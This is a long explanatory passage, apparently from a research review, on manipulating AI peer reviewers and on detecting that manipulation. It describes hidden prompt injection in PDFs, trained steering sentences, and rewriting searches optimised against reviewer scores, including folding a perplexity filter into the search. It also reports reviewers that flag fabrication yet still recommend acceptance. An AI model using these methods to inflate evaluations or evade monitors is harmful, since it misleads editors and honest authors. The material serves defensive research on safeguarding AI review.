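A model that resists a crude command can still be influenced by better-written text. In *SafeReview*, Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write 8 to 12 sentences that steer a reviewer towards a good opinion. They trained it against an open reviewer model, then tested the sentences on commercial models using 300 papers. GPT-5.4's average rating rose from 5.56 to 6.17, and the share of reject-worthy papers it accepted rose from 33% to 52%. Gemini 3 Flash's average rating rose from 5.24 to 7.41, and the share it accepted rose from 20% to 84%.

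### Finding the text without looking inside the model

A PDF stores a paper's characters separately from the way they appear on the page, so software can extract text that a person cannot see. An editor's software can therefore find hidden text easily by comparing the text extracted directly from the PDF with the text that character recognition reads from an image of each page. If direct extraction returns 9,000 words, character recognition returns 8,975, and the missing 25 form a request for a high score, the editor has found the hidden instruction without running the AI reviewer or recording its activations.

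Searching for suspicious words is simpler and was enough to find the 2025 preprints and Brown's example, but it is easier to evade. When Collu and colleagues disguised the key words of one of their prompts, GPT-4o still followed it in 79% of reviews, down from 93%. Comparing the extracted text with the visible text does not depend on the wording, so it should still catch a disguised prompt, as well as the command in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where the two texts differ.

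The comparison will also find small differences in honest papers because character recognition makes mistakes, and a scanned document may have an invisible text layer for good reasons. Something must then decide whether the extra text is a command, and Collu and colleagues point out that a language model given this job could itself be attacked. Text that is visible but hard to notice, like the box in Brown's figure, may appear in both versions, in which case the comparison would miss it. Neither Collu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured how many honest papers such a check would flag.

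A conference could also give the AI reviewer only the text recognised from the page images. This would keep invisible text from the model, but it would no longer be passive monitoring, and the model might lose figures and equations. Switching to another PDF reader may not help. Collu and colleagues tried ChatPDF, which uses its own PDF reader, and the hidden instructions worked in all but one trial.

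### SafeReview's trained defence

Xin and colleagues tried to make the reviewer model itself ignore injected text. Their method, SafeReview, trains an attacker and a defender in turn. The attacker writes sentences for a paper and earns a reward equal to the rise in score:

$$r = s_{\text{attacked}} - s_{\text{clean}}$$

If a paper's rating goes from 4.5 to 7.0, the reward is 2.5. The defender, an open reviewer model called DeepReviewer-14B, then learns from pairs of reviews. One is the review $y^+$ that it wrote for the clean paper, and the other is the review $y^-$ that it wrote for the attacked paper $p'$. Training minimises

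$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid p')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid p')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid p')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid p')}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a review, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before the round, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start of the round the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the model, given the attacked paper, becomes more likely to write the clean review and less likely to write the inflated one. The attacker then trains against the improved defender, and the cycle runs three times.

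On 1,286 ICLR 2024 papers, the undefended model accepted 30.1% of reject-worthy papers without an attack and 48.3% with one. SafeReview lowered the rate under attack to 38.2%, reversing a little over half of the increase. Against a larger attacker, it lowered the rate from 56.4% to 45.3%. Xin and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of reject-worthy papers accepted, not the share of honest papers flagged.

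The repeated rounds changed this measure only modestly, since a single round of training already achieved 40.5% and 46.6%. They improved the ranking of papers more, with a correlation with human scores under the first attack of 0.409 for SafeReview, compared with 0.343 after one round. The defence also did not worsen results on clean papers, where SafeReview accepted 29.5% of those that deserved rejection.

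SafeReview makes the review harder to manipulate but does not flag the paper, so an editor would not learn that an author had tried to cheat. It also requires retraining the reviewer model, which a conference usually cannot do with a rented commercial model.

Xin and colleagues compared it with PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that reads the text in pieces and flags injected instructions. They report that PromptGuard 2 let through 10.6% of reject-worthy papers but blocked 88.1% of accept-worthy ones, and conclude that it flags far too much. But when they raised its threshold, which can only reduce the number of flags, the 88.1% rose to 93.8% and the 10.6% fell to 5.4%. These changes would be expected if the classifier had flagged 10.6% of clean papers and missed 88.1% of attacked ones. Under either interpretation, it was poor at detecting these sentences.

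### What an internal monitor could add

An internal monitor is most useful when the author has put the steering sentences in plain view or only lightly camouflaged them, because the text check then has nothing to compare. If the model's activations change when it treats part of a paper as an instruction, a probe might detect the change regardless of how the file stores the text. Several research groups have built detectors based on this idea, mostly for AI agents rather than reviewers.

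Xin and colleagues also found a possible signal in the ratings alone. DeepReviewer-14B simulates four reviewers, each with its own rating. On 140 papers where the defence had worked, the attack reduced the average standard deviation of the four ratings from 0.88 (roughly the spread of 5, 5, 6 and 7) to 0.09. In at least half of these papers, all four ratings became the same number, almost always a 6. The wording of the four reviews stayed as varied as before.

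Agreement is a form of confidence, so this fits the prediction that manipulation makes an AI reviewer more confident. Using agreement as an alarm would be harder than the drop from 0.88 to 0.09 suggests. Across all the clean test papers, the average variance was 0.315, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.56, so the 140 papers seem to have caused unusual disagreement to begin with. Many honest papers will also get four identical ratings, and Xin and colleagues did not measure how many of them the alarm would flag.

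A prompt that fails to change the review, like those from the 2025 preprints, may leave the ratings and confidence unchanged. The text check can still find it, and activations might also show that the model had read a command, even if it did not follow it.

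## Papers rewritten to raise an AI reviewer's score

A rewritten paper doesn't have to contain any command, so comparing the text in the file with the text on the page may find nothing wrong. Monitoring the model, if it works, would be most valuable for these papers. The most direct evidence on how rewriting affects an AI reviewer's confidence comes from Gal and four co-authors, who changed only the abstracts of 100 papers.

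### Rewriting only the abstract

The papers were 40 rejected submissions to ICLR 2025, 40 rejected papers from Agents4Science 2025 (a conference that allows AI-generated manuscripts) and 20 medical papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. The main results cover the 80 rejected papers, whose authors would have the most to gain from cheating. Only the abstract changed, which made up about 3.5% of a conference paper's tokens.

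Gal's team define a successful manipulation with two functions. $V(x)$ is the score that a consensus of careful human experts would give manuscript $x$, and $f(x)$ is the AI reviewer's score. The author looks for a new version $x'$ such that

$$f(x')\gg f(x)\quad\text{while}\quad |V(x')-V(x)|\le\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ allows for the ordinary noise in human reviewing. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a version that moves the AI score from 4 to 6 and the experts' score from 4.0 to 4.1 qualifies. The new version must also read like normal scientific writing. The team did not measure $V$. They assumed that it stays nearly constant because the experiments, analyses and conclusions do not change.

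They tried three ways to write a new abstract. Meaning-preserving rephrasing is not allowed to add, remove or strengthen anything. Rewriting produces a new abstract from a summary of the whole paper. Overclaiming presents the contribution as more important than the paper may justify.

Each strategy uses the same search. A language model writes four versions of the abstract, and an AI reviewer reviews the paper six times with each version. If the version with the highest average rating beats the current abstract, it becomes the starting point for the next round. Five rounds usually involve 20 abstracts and 120 reviews, take about five minutes, and cost about $1.

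The team compared eight reviews of each original paper with eight of its final version. They counted a significant success if the average rating rose and the probability of such a rise by chance was below 5% in a statistical test. With the best of the three strategies for each paper, the average rating rose for more than 60% of papers and rose significantly for about 38%. Among the successes, the average gain on a ten-point scale was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

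Those gains exclude the papers on which the attack failed. If the failed attacks left scores unchanged on average, the gain across all 80 papers would be about 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash (0.38 × 1.31) and 0.3 for GPT 5.4 Mini. Some of the 38% may also be luck. Three useless strategies, each with a 5% chance of passing the test, would produce at least one apparent success on about 14% of papers, well below the 38% observed.

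The attack worked best on papers that the AI reviewer had rated below 4. More than half of these papers' scores rose significantly, by at least 1.25 points on average, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers' scores, which rose by about 0.75. Abstracts tuned against one model also worked, though less often, on other models and under different reviewing instructions, so an author doesn't need to know which model a conference uses.

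The results for *Nature Communications* were weaker. Gal's team tried only the rewriting strategy there, and it succeeded on four of the 20 papers with Gemini 3 Flash, for an average gain of 0.66. With GPT 5.4 Mini it succeeded on one paper, the number expected by chance at a 5% significance level. These papers are about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract is about 1.5% of the text. They had also passed peer review, which may have left less room for their scores to rise.

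### What happened to the reviewer's confidence

Gal's team report that the attack made AI reviews more confident. They measured confidence by the agreement between the eight ratings. The conference review form they used has no field for reviewers to state their confidence. Agreement rose with rewriting and with meaning-preserving rephrasing, but they report no such rise for overclaiming.

They illustrate the change with a hypothetical paper whose original abstract gets the ratings 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4, 3 and whose new abstract gets 5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5, 5. The mean rises from 3.88 to 5.13, and the standard deviation falls from 0.60 to 0.33. Their own measure of agreement uses entropy, which is zero when all ratings are identical and grows as they spread over more values. If $p_i$ is the share of the eight reviews that give rating $i$,

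$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad \text{consistency}=1+3\left(1-\frac{H}{\ln 8}\right)$$

The original has shares of 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, so its entropy is 0.90 and its consistency is 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 4. The rewritten version has a consistency of 3.46.

An alarm for low confidence, set to flag papers whose ratings have a standard deviation above 0.5, would flag the honest original and miss the manipulated version. An alarm for high confidence would also flag every honest paper that the reviewer rates consistently, and there may be many of those. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review each paper three times and found an average standard deviation of only 0.10. Three whole-number ratings that are not all equal have a standard deviation of at least 0.47, so nearly four in five papers must have received the same rating three times.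 An alarm for unanimous ratings would have flagged them all. The setting they used made the model's output unusually repeatable, and a reviewer with more randomness would repeat its ratings less often.

It is also unclear whether manipulation itself causes the agreement. The consistency results cover only successful attacks, and a rewritten paper passes the significance test more easily if its new ratings happen to cluster. An AI reviewer may also give more consistent ratings to papers it rates 5 or 6 than to papers it rates 3 or 4. In the SafeReview experiments described earlier, four simulated reviewers also converged on one rating under attack, almost always a 6. Separating these explanations would require comparing rewritten papers with honest papers that earned the same rating. Gal's team instead compared each rewritten paper with its original, which an editor never sees.

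The wording of reviews changed far less than the ratings did. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar reviews of the same paper were to each other, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. AI reviews averaged 0.882 for original papers and 0.891 after a language model had rewritten the papers. Human reviews averaged 0.811, so the difference between human and AI reviews of original papers was almost eight times the difference between AI reviews before and after rewriting.

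Another possible signal is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Gal's team measured the abstracts with GPT-2 XL, a much older model than the reviewers. Rewriting made the abstracts slightly less expected, while the other two strategies caused no obvious change. The higher ratings therefore did not come from smoother, more predictable prose. An alarm based on perplexity would have little to work with, since the shift was small and only one of the three strategies produced it.

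An author can also build a perplexity check into the search. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a longer search over abstracts and discarded any candidate whose perplexity was more than 1.2 times the original's. Ratings still rose under all five conferences' review forms. The perplexity of the *reviews* also increased slightly as the score gain grew. Kaneko suggests using this increase to detect attacks, but gives no detection rate or false positive rate. If the effect is real, the review's wording becomes less predictable while the ratings may become more consistent, so an alarm based on wording and one based on ratings could disagree about the same paper.

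All these measurements come from the text of the papers and reviews and from the ratings. None of the studies recorded the reviewer's activations, so manipulation could still leave an internal trace even where the ratings look ordinary.

### Rewriting the whole paper

Yang and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom in a method they call adversarial repackaging. The attacker may rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the methods and analysis, but must not change the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

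In each of up to eight rounds, a language model reads three AI reviews of a paper, lists their complaints and chooses from more than 20 ways to respond. It then edits the paper and gets three new reviews. The new version is kept only if the new reviews contain more praise, are not much harsher about the paper's weaknesses, and improve a combined score.

Repackaging raised the scores of 75.1% of papers by at least one point across three AI reviewers, and the mean gain was 1.21 on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4 was the easiest to influence (87.0% of papers) and GPT-5-mini the hardest (58.4%). The 75.1% is not comparable with the 38% success rate for abstracts, which rests on a statistical test. Repackaging probably has more than twice the effect found for abstracts, even though the mean gains are similar (1.21 and 1.31), because only the repackaging mean includes papers on which the method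 failed.

Polishing the prose contributed little. Yang and colleagues counted how often a round that used a given technique produced a new best version. The rate was 49.3% for repositioning the paper against related work, 44.9% for expanding the discussion, 27.8% for polishing the prose, and 26.5% for putting the method in a formal algorithm box. The average for all rounds was 30.8%.

One paper tested its method on only two datasets. The AI reviewer criticised this and gave the paper a 3. The rewritten version called the same two datasets "complementary data regimes". The reviewer repeated the phrase as a strength, softened its criticism and raised the score to 6. A detector would have to find something unusual in a phrase that an honest author could easily have used.

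Answering criticism worked less reliably than emphasizing strengths. Reviews credited the paper with greater strengths in 86.1% of rounds, but became harsher about its weaknesses in 31.6%. For papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, ratings levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, so AI reviewers do respond to missing evidence, even if better presentation can hide some of the gaps.

Baumann and colleagues raised scores without any search. They gave a language model a paper's source and one AI review and asked for a single rewrite, which cost about 25 cents. They call this paper laundering. On 60 ICLR 2026 papers, the rewrite raised scores by an average of 0.45 points across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model.

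The laundered papers also became more alike, with the average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rising from 0.497 to 0.529. This fits the concern that editing may bring a manuscript closer to normal data. The comparison used a separate model's numerical representation of the text, so the reviewer's own activations might not show the same change.

The laundered papers contained more words of caution ("may", "suggests") and more words of emphasis ("strong", "robust"). Wang and colleagues, who proposed the manuscript alarm, had found that more cautious claims lowered scores. Both results would be a problem for a detector that looked only for a confident tone.

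### Which kinds of rewriting raise scores

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which used 4,080 rewritten versions of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 changed one aspect of each paper at a time, once in the direction meant to help it and once in the opposite direction. Five models then reviewed the rewritten versions. The table gives the average change in score from the original.

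| What changed | Strengthened | Weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of words and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

On average, the way a paper presented its evidence and novelty affected its score most, and fancier language had almost no effect. But the effects varied widely between reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5 usually scored rewritten papers lower than the originals, including most of those meant to be more persuasive. A paper tuned for one reviewer may therefore score worse with another, although the attacks on abstracts and whole papers often transferred to other reviewers.

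Li and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which told the AI reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average score of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, but the reviewers did not become consistently less sensitive to rhetoric. The score gap between papers that emphasised their evidence and papers that downplayed it widened from 0.46 to 0.72 points.

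Low initial scores tended to rise after rewriting, and high ones tended to fall. Part of this may be regression to the mean. In most of the comparisons, each model reviewed each manuscript only once. A paper with a very low score has probably been unlucky as well as weak, so a second score will tend to be higher whatever the author changes. Among papers that GPT-5.5 had first scored at 3 or below, scores rose by an average of at least 0.5 points even when the rewrite downplayed the evidence.

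Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation*, switched off random sampling so that the same text would always get the same score. They made six kinds of edits to the abstracts of 300 ICLR 2024 papers and tested seven AI reviewers. Most of the edits lowered scores on average, but papers with below-average starting scores gained. For example, padding the abstract with inessential detail raised the Qwen3 reviewer's scores for below-average papers by 0.43 points and lowered its scores for the others by 0.21.

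They conclude that regression to the mean can't explain the pattern, but switching off sampling doesn't rule it out entirely. A small change in wording can still raise or lower a score. Some papers score low partly because of an accident of phrasing that almost any rewrite might undo. The same caution applies to the finding that low-rated papers' scores were the easiest to raise by changing the abstract, though averaging eight reviews makes such accidents matter less there.

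Kaneko selected papers in the ICLR format that had low AI scores, averaging 4.2. When a model rewrote them using the scores of its earlier paraphrases, the average rose to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the model. In a control that generated the same number of paraphrases without showing the model any scores, the average rose to 4.6. Chance differences in wording may account for some of the gain, but most of it came from the feedback.

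The experiments look less contradictory when one compares how much feedback the author received.

| Study | Text changed | Feedback from an AI reviewer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, fixed prompts | Abstract | None | Slightly negative for most reviewers |
| Li and colleagues, all six aspects strengthened | Whole paper | None | +0.20 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper | One review | +0.45 |
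| Gal | Abstract | Five rounds | +1.31 and +0.88, successes only |
| Yang and colleagues | Whole paper except evidence | Up to eight rounds | +1.21 |

The studies used different papers and reviewers, so the table allows only a rough comparison. Yang and colleagues compared several methods more fairly by testing them on the same papers with Claude Sonnet 4. A single rewrite of the whole paper raised the score by 0.33 points, and a repeated search over the abstract raised it by 0.46. Repeated revision of the whole paper with a fixed set of techniques raised it by 0.90, and their full method raised it by 1.53.

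Feedback from the reviewer is especially a problem for a trained probe. A probe could learn to detect manipulated papers from examples if they shared one recognisable style, but an author who searches for whatever a given reviewer rewards may end up with a different style for every paper. If the alarm or a close copy of it were available, the author could also add it to the search, as Kaneko did with perplexity.

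### Fabricated results and ignored warnings

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests a different weakness. The researchers had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place, and three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. They set the acceptance threshold using 200 real ICLR submissions. The highest acceptance rate was 82%, for papers that claimed spectacular improvements over earlier work. Under a slightly stricter threshold, the figure was 67%.

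The reviewers sometimes raised concerns about research integrity and recommended the paper anyway. o3 raised such concerns about 38.4% of the papers with spectacular claims, yet gave a third of those it flagged an acceptance-level score. o4-mini raised them about only 4.7% of the papers and gave every one of those an acceptance-level score. A monitor that recorded only the ratings would have missed these warnings in the written reviews.

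Jiang and colleagues then asked the models directly whether papers contained fabricated or unsupported material. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, accuracy ranged from 45% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The best result came from o3 when it wrote a normal review and checked for fabrication at the same time. It flagged 81.6% of the fabricated papers but also 44.9% of the real ones. When it only checked for fabrication, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones.

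Adding the integrity check to the review raised the share of papers about which at least one reviewer expressed concern from 57.3% to 86.0%, but it also raised the acceptance rate from 28% to 44%. Half of the papers were real, so some of the additional papers accepted may have been real. Even so, the reviewers' concerns had little influence on their recommendations.

An internal monitor might still help. If a model can write down a suspicion that its score does not reflect, its activations may also contain suspicions that it never writes down. But a probe that only recovered o3's opinion would repeat its mistakes and flag almost half of the honest authors.

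### Manipulation and honest editing

Clearer writing deserves some credit, so a higher score after rewriting proves manipulation only if the experiment can separate the deserved part of the increase from the undeserved part. The studies used several methods to do this, but none fully separates the two.

Gal's team kept the body of the paper fixed and compared the separate marks on the review form. The marks for soundness and contribution rose more than the mark for presentation. A new abstract cannot make an experiment sounder, which suggests that much of the increase was undeserved. But this evidence isn't decisive, because someone who understands a method better may reasonably judge it to be sounder.

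The two-way design used by Li and colleagues controls better for general polish. The same models rewrote each paper in both directions, so any fluency they added should appear in both versions and largely cancel out in a comparison. The remaining gaps concern emphasis and claims. However, Li and colleagues could not strictly enforce their instructions to preserve the scientific meaning, and software checked only structural features such as citations, equations and figure files.

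To check whether rewriting had changed the meaning, Kaneko asked three PhD students to grade 64 rewritten abstracts from 0 (a completely different meaning) to 2 (the same meaning). Their average grades were between 1.7 and 1.8, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases.

The whole-paper rewrites preserved content less well. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of papers for Yang and colleagues without knowing which version was the original, and 20 pairs met the team's standard for preserved content. The experimental setup scored 1.93 out of 2, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97, which is closest to "partially different". Yang and colleagues interpret this as a change of framing rather than science. But claims are part of a paper's science, and some of the gain in the AI reviewer's score may have come from stronger claims. That would still be manipulation if the evidence did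 not support them, but the rewrite would have changed more than the paper's presentation.

Baumann and colleagues did the least to rule out that the rewritten papers deserved their higher scores. They point out that laundering adds no experiments and that the more substantive edits were mostly invented interpretations. But they accept that AI can make a manuscript more readable, and they did not separate that benefit from the rest of the 0.45-point gain. The most direct test would be to have human experts score both versions of each paper blind. In the studies by Kaneko and by Yang and colleagues, people checked whether the meaning had changed, not whether the new version deserved a higher score.

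Writing style is also becoming an unreliable sign of cheating. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that manuscripts written with the help of language models use more complex language in all three archives it examined. Complex writing goes with greater scientific merit in papers written without such help, but with lower merit in papers written with it. A detector that reacted to polished AI prose would catch some weak papers, but it would also flag honest authors who used language models to correct their English.

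For its most effective strategy, Gal's team asked the rewriting model for a clear, precise and persuasive abstract that was faithful to the paper and avoided hype. An honest author could give a language model the same instructions. The main difference is that the manipulator then generates 20 versions and keeps the one that the AI reviewer scores highest.

The submitted paper contains no record of that search. If an honest author wrote the same text, the reviewer model would compute the same activations, and a detector that uses only those activations could not tell the two authors apart. Such a detector can therefore work only if the search tends to produce papers that honest authors rarely write.

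## Reading an AI judge's confidence from its hidden states

Studies found that AI reviewers' ratings agreed more closely after rewriting, but these studies looked only at what the models wrote. A probe on the reviewer's hidden states, or activations, might show more accurately how far to trust a review. Researchers have mostly tried such probes on simpler AI judges, which choose between two answers to a question. Many of those questions have known answers, so researchers can check whether the judge was right.

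### Training a probe on right and wrong verdicts

*Calibrating LLM Judges*, by Bhaktipriya Radharapu and five colleagues at Meta, describes the method most fully. The judge reads a question and two answers, writes out its reasoning and names the better answer. The researchers store the last token's activations at one middle layer (layer 32 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model). Because the model can use all the earlier text when computing these activations, they may contain information about both the answers and the judge's reasoning.

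The label is $y=1$ for a correct verdict and $y=0$ for a wrong one, and the probe's output $\hat y$, between 0 and 1, serves as the probability that the verdict is right. The team fitted the probe on 4,000 examples and left the judge itself unchanged. Training minimises the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2$$

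Suppose the probe assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to three verdicts, and only the first is correct. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, so the Brier score, which is their mean, is 0.14. An overconfident probe that gave all three verdicts 0.95 would score 0.60. A probe that gave each of them one third, the actual share of correct verdicts, would score 0.22. Its confidence would be right on average, but it would not distinguish the correct verdict from the wrong ones.

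### Calibration compared with two cheaper or simpler signals

Radharapu and colleagues measured calibration mainly with the Kuiper statistic. They sorted the verdicts from the lowest confidence $S_1$ to the highest $S_n$, wrote $R_j=1$ for a correct verdict and $R_j=0$ for a wrong one, and kept a running total:

$$C_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j-S_j)\,S_j,\qquad \text{Kuiper}=\max_k C_k-\min_k C_k$$

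The total starts at $C_0=0$, and the extra factor $S_j$ gives confident verdicts more weight. For the three predictions above, the total moves from 0 to −0.013, −0.133 and −0.103, so the Kuiper error is 0.133. If confidence exceeds accuracy over a long stretch of verdicts, the total keeps falling and the error grows.

The table gives Kuiper errors for the Llama 70B judge; lower is better. Repeated sampling used ten runs per verdict, which took about ten times as much computation as the probe.

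| Test set | Judge's accuracy | Stated confidence | Repeated sampling | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 60–75%, by subject | 0.135 | 0.211 | 0.017 |
| PPE Preference | 66% | 0.123 | 0.231 | 0.040 |
| JudgeBench | 64% | 0.152 | 0.231 | 0.062 |
| RewardBench | 89% | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.065 |

PPE Correctness contains questions with objectively right and wrong answers in mathematics, science, coding and similar subjects, while PPE Preference records which answer people preferred. The probe was trained on other examples from these two datasets, but on none from JudgeBench or RewardBench. It was not always the best method even on the datasets it was trained on. With a Qwen judge on PPE Preference, its error was 0.066, compared with 0.048 for repeated sampling.

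The RewardBench result probably reflects the test set more than the judge's ability to assess its own accuracy. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI judges tend to be overconfident, and an easy test set hides this. A judge that reported 90% confidence in every verdict would look almost perfectly calibrated on RewardBench, where it is right 89% of the time, but would be 26 points too confident on JudgeBench. The probe learned from data on which the judge made many more mistakes, and its estimates stayed too cautious on easier questions.

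A separate comparison of training methods supports this explanation. When the team replaced the Brier score with cross-entropy, another standard measure of error for probabilities, the probe's Kuiper error fell from 0.117 to 0.037 on RewardBench but rose from 0.030 to 0.118 on PPE Preference. Neither version was well calibrated on both, so a conference would have to know roughly how often its AI reviewer is right before choosing between them.

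The prompt also told the judge to state any uncertainty before giving its verdict. The probe could therefore pick up hedging that the judge had already written, as well as information in the activations that never appeared in the text. The instruction is sensible if the aim is good calibration, but it makes the probe less independent of the judge's words. If a manipulated manuscript led an AI reviewer to write a review with no hedging, the probe would lose part of its signal.

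### Good calibration with poor ranking

An alarm has to rank bad verdicts above good ones, and the probe helped much less with this. For Llama 70B on JudgeBench, it had cut the Kuiper error by more than half, but its AUROC for separating right from wrong verdicts was 0.581, compared with 0.580 for stated confidence. Across seven judges, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. It beat stated confidence for six of them, but never by more than 0.06.

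A probe can be well calibrated without separating right verdicts from wrong ones. If it assigned 0.64 to every JudgeBench verdict, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because the judge is right 64% of the time, but its AUROC would be 0.5. A probe can also separate right from wrong and still be poorly calibrated. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared several kinds of probe on a model that forecasts events. Two of them separated right from wrong forecasts about equally well, but one was persistently overconfident and the other was not.

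### Do activations add anything to output confidence?

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, asked seven language models 500 trivia questions and tried to predict which answers were wrong. They compared a probe of the model's hidden states with output confidence, meaning the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. Output confidence predicted errors better for five of the seven models. The largest gap in the results table was 0.761 to 0.660, though the abstract gives a larger one. The probe did better only for the two smallest models, where neither method worked well.

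All seven models are small and fairly old, and trivia answers are short. Token probabilities are much less useful when a judge writes out its reasoning first. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, a method based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.51 for Llama 70B on JudgeBench, compared with 0.58 for the probe. An AI reviewer's score usually comes with a long review, so the score is more like the judge's verdict than like a trivia answer.

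Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested judges that answered only "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a program was correct, and checked the verdicts by running the programs. With gpt-oss-20b as judge, the probe predicted whether the verdict was correct with an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.569 for the probability the judge gave its verdict. With Qwen3-Coder the gap was small, at 0.699 for the probe and 0.672 for the verdict's probability. On a different collection of programming problems, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.48 for both judges, below that of the verdict's probability.

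They also tried a more elaborate probe that reads only the part of the activations that controls the verdict. With Qwen3-Coder, it reached an AUROC of 0.73 when the programming language changed, but only about 0.62 among programs written for the same problem. Much of its success came from recognising problems on which the judge was unreliable. A probe on an AI reviewer could likewise learn which research topics the reviewer handles badly, which would help little in telling a manipulated paper from an honest one on the same topic.

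In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe performed about as well as the best output-based signal, with Brier scores of 0.184 and 0.187 after the researchers recalibrated all the signals. Someone who can already read token probabilities or run the judge repeatedly may therefore gain little from a probe. A probe is easier to justify for a judge that reasons at length, mostly because it replaces ten runs with one.

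### Predictions before the model writes anything

A probe can read a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model generates the output needed to measure output confidence. A conference could use the probe to send a submission to a human before the model starts its review. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, this early signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.66 for one model and 0.63 for another.

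Results were better on other tasks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, since longer tasks tend to be harder. A probe at the end of the forecasting model's prompt reached about 0.76.

These probes predict failure, possibly by recognising difficult tasks. Roy and colleagues also tested whether their probe had found a cause of errors. They shifted the model's activations along the probe's direction, at six different strengths in each of the seven models, and no wrong answer became right. The shift may have been too crude, but the result is also consistent with the probe detecting a signal that accompanies errors without causing them. That signal could easily be missing when an author has caused the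 error on purpose.

### What a model registers after it has answered

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, give the best evidence that activations can hold more information than a model reports. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. In a new prompt, they then showed the model its answer and had it label the answer correct or incorrect and try again. The model labelled 98% of its correct answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

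The researchers used a probe to read the model's hidden state at the line break directly after the answer, before the instruction to check it. When the answer was wrong, the probe predicted whether the model would notice the mistake, with an AUROC of 0.958. The best combination of outward signals, including stated confidence and token probabilities, reached 0.715. When the model changed a wrong answer, the probe also gave some indication of whether the new one would be right (0.614), but the outward signals did not (0.475).

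The model uses these activations to check its answer. When Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the model's view of its answer, it could no longer spot errors. Restoring the original activations at just the line break, in a single layer, recovered about 74% of that ability.

The 0.958 is for predicting the model's own opinion of its answer, which makes the probe less useful as a manuscript alarm than the figure suggests. The model endorsed 68% of its wrong answers, and an accurate probe would predict endorsement for those too. If a strategic manuscript fooled a reviewer model, the probe would likewise tend to confirm the model's good opinion of the paper.

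*Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar in conversations. The researchers fitted a confidence probe to a model's first answer, froze the probe, and tracked its reading after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model kept. That could be a serious weakness in a judge that someone can talk out of a correct verdict. According to *Jagged Judges*, when AI judges change their verdicts after rewording or a challenge, they go from right to wrong far more often than the reverse.

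### Inputs that shift confidence

An irrelevant detail can change a model's confidence. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) built 155 sets of four physics problems. The problems in each set differ in only one detail, which a computer algebra system proved cannot affect the answer. One set asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer, 36 joules, every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by a factor of 2.8 when the stated floor area increased from 10 to 80 square metres.

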